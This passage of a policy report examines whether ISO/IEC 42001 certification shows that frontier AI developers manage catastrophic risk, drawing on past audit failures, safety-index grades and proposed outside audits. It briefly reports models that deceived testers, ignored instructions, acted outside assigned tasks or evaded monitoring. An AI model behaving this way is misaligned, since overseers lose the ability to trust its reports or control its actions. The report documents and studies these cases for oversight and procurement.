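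The French courts took longer and disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the Aix ruling in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, had meanwhile received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

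After the scandal, the EU changed the rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such rule, and its auditors normally announce their visits, as TÜV Rheinland did.

PIP's fraud worked because the auditors examined its management system rather than the product, where the danger was. At a frontier developer, the equivalent would be a released model that behaves differently from the one in the test records. This could happen without dishonesty if staff tested one version and released another with weaker filters.

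### The factory fire in Karachi

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, mainly for the German discount chain KiK. On 11 September 2012, a fire at its factory killed more than 250 workers. Many couldn't get out because exits were locked and windows had bars.

About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a standard on working conditions from the American non-profit Social Accountability International. RINA had used a local firm for the inspection.

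A court in Pakistan found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money, and sentenced two men to death. The finding affects who is to blame for the fire, but it does little to defend the certificate, because workers need a way out of a burning building whoever lit the fire.

Anyone could see the barred windows, whereas finding the problem with PIP's silicone took a laboratory test or a look at the accounts. SA8000 requires both a safe workplace and procedures for managing safety. So even a standard with more specific requirements than ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't necessarily prevent a bad audit.

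A door that is open on the day of an audit can be locked the next morning, so even a good inspector can miss the problem. Safeguards on an AI model can change just as quickly, and auditors on an annual visit see them for a few days at most.

The ban on outsourcing ISO/IEC 42001 audits closes one of the gaps in this case, but a certification body's own auditors can still do a poor inspection.

### From injuries to catastrophes

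Even if the 20% reduction in workplace injuries is entirely real, there are several reasons not to conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by a similar amount.

Managers of a warehouse with ten injuries a year can quickly find out whether their safety measures work. If they move a shelf and the injuries continue, they can try something else. A management system is supposed to improve a company through this cycle of measuring and correcting, which clauses 9 and 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 also describe. A frontier developer that has never had a catastrophe gets no such feedback, because its record is the same whether its safeguards are excellent or it has been lucky.

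Researchers face the same problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, they would need roughly 350 events in an uncertified group, plus a certified group of the same size. If each warehouse had ten injuries a year, 35 uncertified warehouses would provide enough events in one year, though a real study would need more because warehouses differ. If each AI company had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the same test would need 350,000 years of company records in each group. Eight companies would take more than 40,000 years to produce the records for one group.

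Disasters also tend to have different causes from frequent accidents. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions and leaks. Helmets and handrails help prevent injuries, but they don't control the pressure in a tank. Similarly, a developer that reduces its model's rate of wrong refund advice from 4% to 0.6% has learned little about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

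The chemical industry offers a more direct test. Members of its American trade association follow common safety and environmental rules under a programme called Responsible Care, which at some point began to require outside certification. Li, an economist at Binghamton University, compared accidents at members' plants with accidents at similar plants outside the programme from 1995 to 2010, before and after this change. On average, certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents, even after allowing for the kinds of company that join the programme. The study could have missed a modest benefit, but its result is less encouraging than the one for injuries, and chemical accidents are closer to the harms that worry people about frontier AI.

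Incentives differ too. An employer pays for workplace injuries every year, through insurance, lost working time and the cost of replacing staff, so it has a financial reason to make its safety system work. Most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on people with no connection to the developer. Once the damage exceeds what a company can pay, any further damage makes no financial difference to it.

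Finally, unlike the risk of a falling shelf, some catastrophic risks involve people who look for a way past the safeguards and move on to the next weakness when a developer fixes the last one. A procedure that worked well last year may be useless against them, even if staff still follow it perfectly.

There is also a reasonable case that certification helps. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed American manufacturers with the certificate and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profits all improved after certification. The gains were larger at firms with greater complexity and coupling. The sociologist Charles Perrow used these terms to explain disasters such as nuclear accidents. In a complex and tightly coupled plant, one fault can affect other parts unexpectedly and too fast for anyone to intervene.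 If management systems help most in such plants, they might be more useful against catastrophes than the injury figures suggest. But Lo and colleagues measured ordinary business and safety performance, not catastrophes, so this remains a hypothesis.

Some of the evidence on older certificates applies to AI, because controls against rare catastrophes depend on routine tasks. Engineers remove access for people who have left, install security updates, answer alarms and check that a filter for dangerous requests is running. Each task can go wrong every week, so a company can count the failures and correct them, as a warehouse does with injuries. It is reasonable to expect a well-run management system to help. If Birch's filter stops working on a Friday night, an audited repair procedure makes someone more likely to fix it before Monday.

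Lenient auditors and half-hearted companies are probably a problem for ISO/IEC 42001 as well, since neither problem depends on how often the harm occurs. Auditors of AI management systems have the same motive to keep their clients as environmental auditors do. A developer that wants only the certificate can neglect its AI management system, just as some factories neglected their environmental ones.

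The evidence from older certificates is least useful for a developer's most important decisions, such as whether a dangerous-capability evaluation was hard enough or whether to release a model that did worryingly well on it. A developer makes these decisions a few times a year and may never find out which were wrong. In that case, a researcher comparing certified and uncertified developers wouldn't find out either.

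## Have certified AI companies managed severe risks better?

Certified AI developers score higher on average than uncertified developers in the best-known independent safety rating. But two of the certified developers score very badly, and there are too few companies to show whether certification made any difference.

### What would a fair test look like?

To test whether certification improves risk management, a researcher would need to compare how certified and uncertified developers handle catastrophic risk, using a measure that gives no credit for the certificate itself. The comparison would need scores from before and after certification, because the earlier scores would help separate the certificate's effect from the possibility that developers who already managed risk well were more likely to get certified.

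A usable measure does exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, none of which concerns ISO/IEC 42001. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its indicators fall into six areas, and three of these are close to catastrophic risk:

- **Risk assessment:** whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test them or check the results.
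- **Safety frameworks:** how good the company's published frontier safety framework is.
- **Existential safety:** whether the company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitors the models it uses internally and does relevant research.

Seven experts on AI and its governance read evidence that the Institute had collected up to 3 June 2026, including the companies' own documents, news reports and answers to a survey that five of the nine companies returned. The experts graded the areas they knew about and decided how much each indicator mattered. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

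Sorting the nine companies into certified and uncertified is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have certificates, and so does Google for its cloud business and the Gemini app. According to the China Quality Certification Centre's *CQC Issued the First Artificial Intelligence Management System Certificate to Alibaba Cloud* (2024), Alibaba Cloud got one on 28 August 2024, months before AWS or Anthropic announced theirs. The Chinese developer Z.ai has one too.

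Certification is unconfirmed for the other four companies. Mistral lists SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 on its help page, but not ISO/IEC 42001. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) refers to ISO/IEC 42001, but a company can refer to the standard without being audited. It is unclear whether Meta or DeepSeek has a certificate.

### Do certified companies get better grades?

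| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Certified | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Certified | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Google products certified | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Certified | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Certified | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
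| xAI | Unconfirmed | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Unconfirmed | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Unconfirmed | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

If Google DeepMind counts as certified, the five certified developers average 1.74 and the other four 0.69, a gap of about one full grade. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this. If five certificates had been assigned at random among these nine companies, the holders would have ranked this high as a group only about 3% of the time. But if Mistral also had a certificate, that figure would rise to 19%.

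The gap comes almost entirely from the three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Without them, certified companies average about 0.9 and the others about 0.7. All three can afford the staff to prepare for an audit and sell to large companies that ask for certificates, so they would have had good reasons to get certified regardless of their views on the risk of biological weapons.

A buyer who treated the certificate as a sign of good catastrophic-risk practice would also misjudge some companies badly. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are certified, yet both got an F for risk assessment and neither has published a frontier safety framework. Meta, which has no known certificate, did better than both in those two areas.

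Nine companies are also far too few to measure the effect of certification. Given how widely these scores vary, a simple comparison would need about 12 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one grade. Detecting an improvement of a third of a grade, such as from C to C+, would take about 125 in each group. Good scores from before certification would reduce the number needed, but nine would very likely still be too few.

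On existential safety, only the three leaders scored above F. The experts found that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy", but scored them higher because they had done more research and supported outside researchers. ISO/IEC 42001 requires neither, so certification is unlikely to explain this difference.

### What the experts noticed that the auditors may not have

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't forbid some of the weaknesses the experts found. None of the nine companies had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model increases people's ability to do harm. The experts also found almost no independent review of the companies' safety evaluations, and one wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit".

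Anthropic does have an independent audit of its AI management system. The expert presumably meant a review of the safety evaluations themselves, since the Institute's indicator measures whether outsiders verify and criticise their quality. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't have to do that.

The Institute also reports no clear whistleblowing channel at Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which seems to conflict with their certificates because control A.3.3 of the standard requires a process for staff to report concerns. Both companies may have a process that they don't publish. They could also have excluded the control with a written reason, or the channel could be weaker than the experts would accept. A buyer could find out by asking for the statement of applicability and the reporting procedure.

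### How far to trust the grades

The Institute relies mostly on what companies publish, and says it can't easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. This matters a great deal for Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer the survey and whose auditors may have read risk assessments that the experts never saw. The Institute also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

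Two indicators reward agreement with the Institute. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could have excellent safeguards and do neither. But these are only two of the ten indicators in the information-sharing area, so they can't have moved the overall scores much.

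The Institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. The report is also inconsistent in places. It gives OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text, but the discrepancy is small because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes the grades as more useful for comparing suppliers' governance than for ranking products, and says they don't certify how safely a model performs.

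SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". Certified companies took the top two places here as well, but Meta came ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policies.

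The two ratings partly overlap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from SaferAI, divided their 65 criteria into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The Future of Life Institute rates safety frameworks under the same four headings, which it adapted from SaferAI's work. If SaferAI's idea of good risk management is mistaken, both ratings could be wrong in the same way.

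### Did grades improve after certification?

The Institute's earlier editions allow a rough comparison over time. The 2024 grades below come from an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Developer | Certificate | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
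| Anthropic | Announced January 2025 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Google Cloud's announced December 2024 | D+ or lower | C | C |
| OpenAI | Date unknown | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Date unknown | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Issued August 2024 | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | Unconfirmed | D+ or lower | D | F |

Anthropic's grade rose by a third of a grade after certification. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate, and Google DeepMind's grade rose afterwards, though it isn't clear that the certificate covers the laboratory. But Meta's grade rose more than Anthropic's, from an F to a D+, without any known certificate, so something other than certification can raise a company's grade. The Institute may also have changed how it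 grades. Nearly all the indicators in the 2026 edition come from the previous one, so the last two columns are easier to compare with each other than with 2024.

SaferAI's scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved the other way. Both companies scored lower in 2025 than in October 2024, when neither had announced a certificate. SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

Grades for existential safety hardly changed. In the winter 2025 edition, according to The Independent, no company scored above a D and five got an F. In summer 2026 the best grade was a D+, and the same five companies got an F, along with Mistral, which the Institute was grading for the first time. By then, Alibaba Cloud had been certified for almost two years.

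### The model that OpenAI didn't release

The most interesting test of a certified company's procedures came in September 2026, after the experts had finished their work, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model had fallen short of its bar for safety.

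*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. It also reports that in internal tests, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

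One can read this as a failure. OpenAI had trained a more capable model that deceived its testers, and discovered the deception about a month before the planned launch. A company that knew how to make its models honest wouldn't have been in that position. The tests may also have missed similar behaviour in earlier models that OpenAI did release.

It can equally be read as a success. OpenAI tested the model before release, found a serious problem and gave up a product it wanted to sell. A company without such tests would have released the same model and learned about the deception from its customers. In July, the Future of Life Institute had quoted Stuart Russell, one of its experts, as saying that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's decision is evidence against that claim, at least in this case.

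Both readings can be true, because the first concerns OpenAI's ability to align its models and the second its procedure for releasing them. ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with the procedure. Control A.6.2.5 requires a system to meet the company's own requirements before deployment. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't meet them and OpenAI didn't deploy it, so an auditor would probably conclude that the management system worked as intended. The auditor could still ask what OpenAI had changed in its training, because a company has to revise its treatment of a risk when the treatment doesn't work.

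But the certificate doesn't explain why the bar was high enough to stop this model, since OpenAI sets the bar itself.

Cancelling a public release also doesn't address use inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testers finished testing an earlier model only after it had been used broadly inside the company. If OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra the same way, its employees may already have been using a model that went beyond its instructions for their work.

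Counting cancelled releases would be a poor way to compare certified and uncertified developers. A developer that never cancels a release may have very safe models, or may have tests that no model could fail.

### A resignation and a test of Claude

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

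Robinson's resignation from OpenAI isn't itself a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI would have to tell its certification body if losing him might affect its ability to keep meeting the standard, and it would need someone competent to take over his work. His criticism of the company's culture is more serious but harder for an auditor to use. China Quality Certification Centre describes organisational culture as pivotal to the standard, but an auditor has to tie every nonconformity to a specific requirement, and a broken culture doesn't clearly breach one. The auditor could still interview Robinson's former colleagues and check whether any of them had reported concerns through the company's own channel.

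Also in October, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had behaved harmfully and deceptively in one of its tests, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Under the standard, the model's behaviour wouldn't in itself be a nonconformity, just as one wrong answer about refunds wouldn't be. Anthropic's response would matter more. If its risk assessment had assumed that its models wouldn't behave like this, the auditors could reasonably expect a new assessment. Failing to do one could be a nonconformity, although Anthropic has some freedom to judge when a change is significant enough to require it.

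### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, 13 months after announcing its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse this change, and one of the institute's experts wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. Some of these companies hold certificates and one has no known certificate, so certification doesn't seem to have prevented these reversals.

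ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a company to keep its policy unchanged. Auditors compare a company's conduct with the policy in force, so once Anthropic had changed its policy, they would have had no grounds to object, except perhaps to how it made the change.

A policy's wording doesn't fully predict what a company will do, though. In April 2026, two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks on them.

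### Would anyone see a certification body react?

A certification body could have responded to any of these events by asking OpenAI for an explanation, adding time to the next surveillance audit or raising a nonconformity. Its confidentiality rules would generally have prevented it from disclosing this, so the absence of a public response is weak evidence that it did nothing.

A suspended or withdrawn certificate would be easier to notice, because a buyer can ask the certification body whether a certificate is still valid. But a valid certificate would show only that the body hadn't taken its most drastic step.

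Companies can publish audit results themselves, as AWS did after its clean surveillance audit, but they have little reason to publish bad ones.

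## What else could a buyer ask for?

A certified developer has already written many of the documents a careful buyer would want, because its auditors needed them. The buyer can ask for those first, then look for someone who has tested the models.

### Getting more from the certificate

A buyer could first ask for the scope statement. According to Manimbo and Sigman, certification has an explicit scope that specifies the company's role and the AI systems and components covered. If the model the buyer wants isn't listed, the buyer should ask why.

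A buyer can check the statement of applicability for controls against catastrophic risk and for the developer's frontier safety framework. If the framework isn't listed, the buyer can ask whether the audited system includes it.

The risk criteria matter most, and the buyer needs only the line that states what the developer does about a risk that seems very unlikely but could kill thousands of people. That line would distinguish Birch, which requires safeguards, from Alder, which doesn't. Manimbo and Sigman add that a company must log its risks in a register and show the register to its auditor. A developer that considered biological weapons should therefore have an entry for them, and a buyer can ask for just that entry.

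The buyer can also ask which nonconformities remained open after the last audit, and when the developer has to fix them.

Suppliers usually release the certificate, and Microsoft also offers customers the audit report. They decide whether to share the other documents. A large customer that signs a confidentiality agreement will probably get the statement of applicability, but risk criteria and open nonconformities are more sensitive, and a small customer may get neither. It can still ask for a written answer to a single question, such as whether the developer's rules allow it to accept a risk of mass deaths without safeguards. A false answer has legal consequences if it is part of the contract.

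### Certificates that involve testing

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails or changing files. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with an annual audit and new technical tests every quarter.

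AIUC-1 certification includes testing the product itself. According to Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation to do these audits, an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can be certified. Schellman says the tests look for problems including invented facts, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. If the furniture shop let its chatbot pay refunds without a human involved, the shop's business customers would learn more about the chatbot's behaviour from AIUC-1 certification than from ISO/IEC 42001.

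AIUC-1 certification would tell buyers less about catastrophic risk. Two of the standard's six areas are called Safety and Society, and Zeltser warns that a supplier can satisfy some of their controls with documents alone. The supplier also chooses which agent to certify, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent". The known holders include Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, and UiPath, which Schellman audited. Neither is a frontier developer. Buyers can look up certified companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register.

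AIUC has more conflicts of interest than an ISO/IEC 42001 certification body. It wrote the requirements, accredits the auditors, helps suppliers fix gaps, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids a certification body to sell its clients help with fixing gaps. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives AIUC a good reason to take data leaks seriously but a weaker reason to take catastrophes seriously, because an insurer can't pay out more than it has, and policies normally cap what it owes.

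HITRUST, an American organisation that sells security certifications, offers one for AI security. Its requirements include logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs, control over changes to models, and security evaluations such as red teaming. HITRUST argues that ISO/IEC 42001 intentionally doesn't cover cybersecurity in depth, and presents its own certification as a supplement.

HITRUST has a stake in that argument, but the text of the standard supports it. HITRUST's draft table matching the two sets of requirements is less reliable. Several headings it attributes to ISO/IEC 42001, such as "Policies to address the use of AI", aren't in that standard and seem to come from ISO/IEC 38507, a guide for boards.

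For a frontier developer, HITRUST's certification would mainly address the risk of theft and tampering. A buyer should ask whether it covers the computers that store unreleased model weights, since a developer could secure its public service well but leave its research systems exposed. Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

### Outside reviews of the developer's safety work

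A few outsiders have begun to review developers' claims about severe risks. METR, for instance, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count this review among the first examples of the audits they propose, in which experts with access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

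The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier model that only its researchers use, or staff may relax a filter the week after the audit. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust a result. Its cost estimates are very rough.

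| Level | Length of the audit | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
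| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities but take most of what the company tells them on trust. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't have to produce such a finding.

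At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the developer's own evaluations and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. PIP's auditors never made the equivalent check on its implants. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit, which was also part of the Gujarat experiment.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year if companies invested in it, but that the two higher levels weren't yet feasible.

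A buyer can't order one of these audits from AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that isn't really trying to be the auditor, though it plans some pilots. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists AIUC among AVERI's funders. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC and three for METR, so some of the people recommending outside assessment also provide it. But the paper's descriptions of what each level would miss are unusually frank, and a seller would have little reason to write them.

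A related proposal, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), deals with models that only a developer's staff use. It would give outside evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would first examine how the developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Chief executives of frontier developers have committed to hosting such assessments. The reports would give buyers evidence about internal models, which the ISO/IEC 42001 scopes may or may not cover.

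### Auditors by the end of the year

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promise follows a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm certified Anthropic's AI management system and would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors. But if she is right, a developer could keep its promise by hiring the firm that already does its ISO/IEC 42001 audits and giving it a narrow scope. From January, a buyer should ask each of the six whom it hired, what the auditor may examine and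 whether customers will see the findings.

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. The act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent compliance audit every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law also has rules on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so buyers should eventually be able to read something about each audit without negotiating for it.

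The Illinois audits could share a weakness with ISO/IEC 42001. Brundage and colleagues point out that laws on frontier AI contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require a developer to have policies, so an auditor may again end up checking the company against its own rules. But in Illinois those rules must deal with catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, so a developer can't leave the subject out of scope.

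Other states are working on rules for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two 2026 California laws. One is to develop standards for organisations that verify AI safety, and the other bars anyone not on a state register from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

### Government tests before release

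The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some frontier models before release. They don't sell certificates or depend on the developer's fees. They can also find things a developer would prefer not to advertise. In October, for example, the UK institute reported deceptive behaviour by a Claude model.

Government tests of AI models are hard to use in procurement. Developers choose whether to take part, and one round of testing covers one version of a model. If a supplier mentions a government test, the buyer still needs to know what the testers looked for and what they found.

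In the United States, a buyer may not be able to find out how the government evaluates models. An executive order of June 2026 gave the government 30 days to review powerful models before release, down from 90 in a draft (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). A voluntary review system followed (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework behind it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the president to release the framework.

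Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a weapons test could help people who want to cause harm. But the government could publish which risks it tests for and which version of each model it examined without revealing the test questions.

### Five questions to replace one

Suppose a bank wants to use Claude and its questionnaire asks, "Are you certified to ISO/IEC 42001?" Anthropic answers yes, and the bank learns very little about catastrophic risk. It could ask these five questions instead:

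| Question | Evidence that would count | What Anthropic has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous capabilities did you test this model for, and what did you find? | A report on the version for sale, with the tests, dates and results | Much of it, in Risk Reports with some redactions |
| What result would make you add safeguards or hold back a model? | Written thresholds, the safeguards for each, and who decides | Four thresholds and planned safeguards, but no unconditional commitment to stop |
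| Who outside the company has checked your safety claims? | The reviewer's own report, including what access they had and who paid | Reviews by METR of some of its reports on sabotage risk |
| How do you protect and monitor models that only your staff use? | A security target for unreleased weights, the result of an outside attempt to break in, and rules for internal use | A description of how it protects weights, which doesn't show how well the protection works |
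| Will you tell us if a safeguard fails or you weaken your policy? | A contract term with a deadline | Changes to its policy, but no general promise to tell customers about failed safeguards |

The bank can answer most of the first two questions itself in an afternoon. It should check whether the Risk Report covers the version it is buying and whether Anthropic ran a human uplift trial on that model.

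The bank would need to ask the last three questions by email. The replies are more likely than the companies' thresholds to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI or Google, because all three publish them. If Anthropic replies that its certified AI management system covers internal models, the bank should ask for the page of the statement of applicability or audit report that shows this.

The fifth question is the only one that would require Anthropic to do something new. California's law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but those reports don't help a bank decide whether to keep using the model. Banks already negotiate similar terms about data breaches, so their lawyers would know how to write this term.

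### Would the answers do any good?

Most buyers can't judge a dangerous-capability evaluation. A bank's purchasing team wouldn't know whether 30 students are enough for a trial of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a developer could send an impressive report about a poor test. The team can still check whether the report covers the current model, whether an outsider has signed it, and whether it mentions weapons. These checks catch missing evidence but will often let bad evidence through.

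Buyers could narrow that gap by sharing the work. Universities already share a questionnaire, and they could also share one expert's reading of each developer's reports. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that many companies could rely on the audits they propose without testing the models themselves. At the low estimate for AAL-1, 100 large customers could pay for an audit with $3,000 each. These customers would then also be the auditor's clients, which would reduce the developer's influence over the auditor.

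The harder objection is that buyers have little reason to care. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the bank would suffer along with everyone else, but its choice of supplier would barely change the odds of such an epidemic. It will therefore sensibly spend more time on price and data protection.

Some controls against catastrophe also protect the bank directly. Thieves who can reach a developer's model weights may be able to reach its customers' data, and an agent that ignores its instructions could do so in the bank's own systems. Insurance may give the bank another reason to ask for such controls, since some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI and could offer better terms to companies that use audited models. Even so, the bank has less incentive than society to prevent an epidemic.

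Governments have much better reasons to ask, because they answer to the people who would be harmed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier AI audits when they buy AI, particularly for health and defence. They concede that purchasing won't reach every developer, since some sell little to businesses or governments, and a company could train a dangerous model without selling it to anyone. Only a legal duty like the one in Illinois reaches developers that don't depend on these sales.

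A longer questionnaire could just produce more paperwork. Once hundreds of buyers ask the same five questions, a developer will assign someone to polish the answers, which may improve while the safeguards stay the same. Brundage and colleagues warn of this risk in their own proposal, since companies may work towards whatever the auditors measure.

The bank can limit the problem by asking only for documents that the developer or an outside reviewer has written for another purpose. Anthropic, for example, needs its thresholds and test results to decide whether to release a model, even if no bank reads them. The bank should also send the questions only to frontier developers. A firm that sells a scheduling assistant built on Claude can't answer them, and would have to forward them to Anthropic or make something up.

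Fewer than ten companies would then have to answer, and each could publish its answers once for all its customers, so the paperwork would be modest. The questions would change what developers do only if buyers were willing to choose a different supplier when the answers are bad, and few have shown that they are.

### Could ISO close the gap itself?

It is unclear whether SC 42, the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, has begun to revise the standard or to write one on risks from frontier models. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a review of ISO/IEC 42001 should begin by the end of 2028. A buyer can check for new projects on ISO's public list of the committee's work. ISO/IEC 42003, the implementation guide that the committee registered in 2025, can advise developers on severe risks, but a guide can't add requirements for certification.

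A revision of the standard could add a few sentences requiring every developer of general-purpose models to assess the risks of weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, to explain in writing any decision to accept such a risk without safeguards, and to include models used only by its staff. Auditors could check all of this with the methods they already use. Alder could still accept the risk of a biological attack, but it would have to give the auditors its reasons, and a buyer would know what to ask for.

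Specific tests and thresholds fit less well in an ISO standard, because the committee takes years to revise one and models change in months. AIUC updates its requirements every quarter, which is easier for one company than for an international committee. ISO could put the tests in a separate document that experts revise often, and require developers to use the current version or explain why they haven't.
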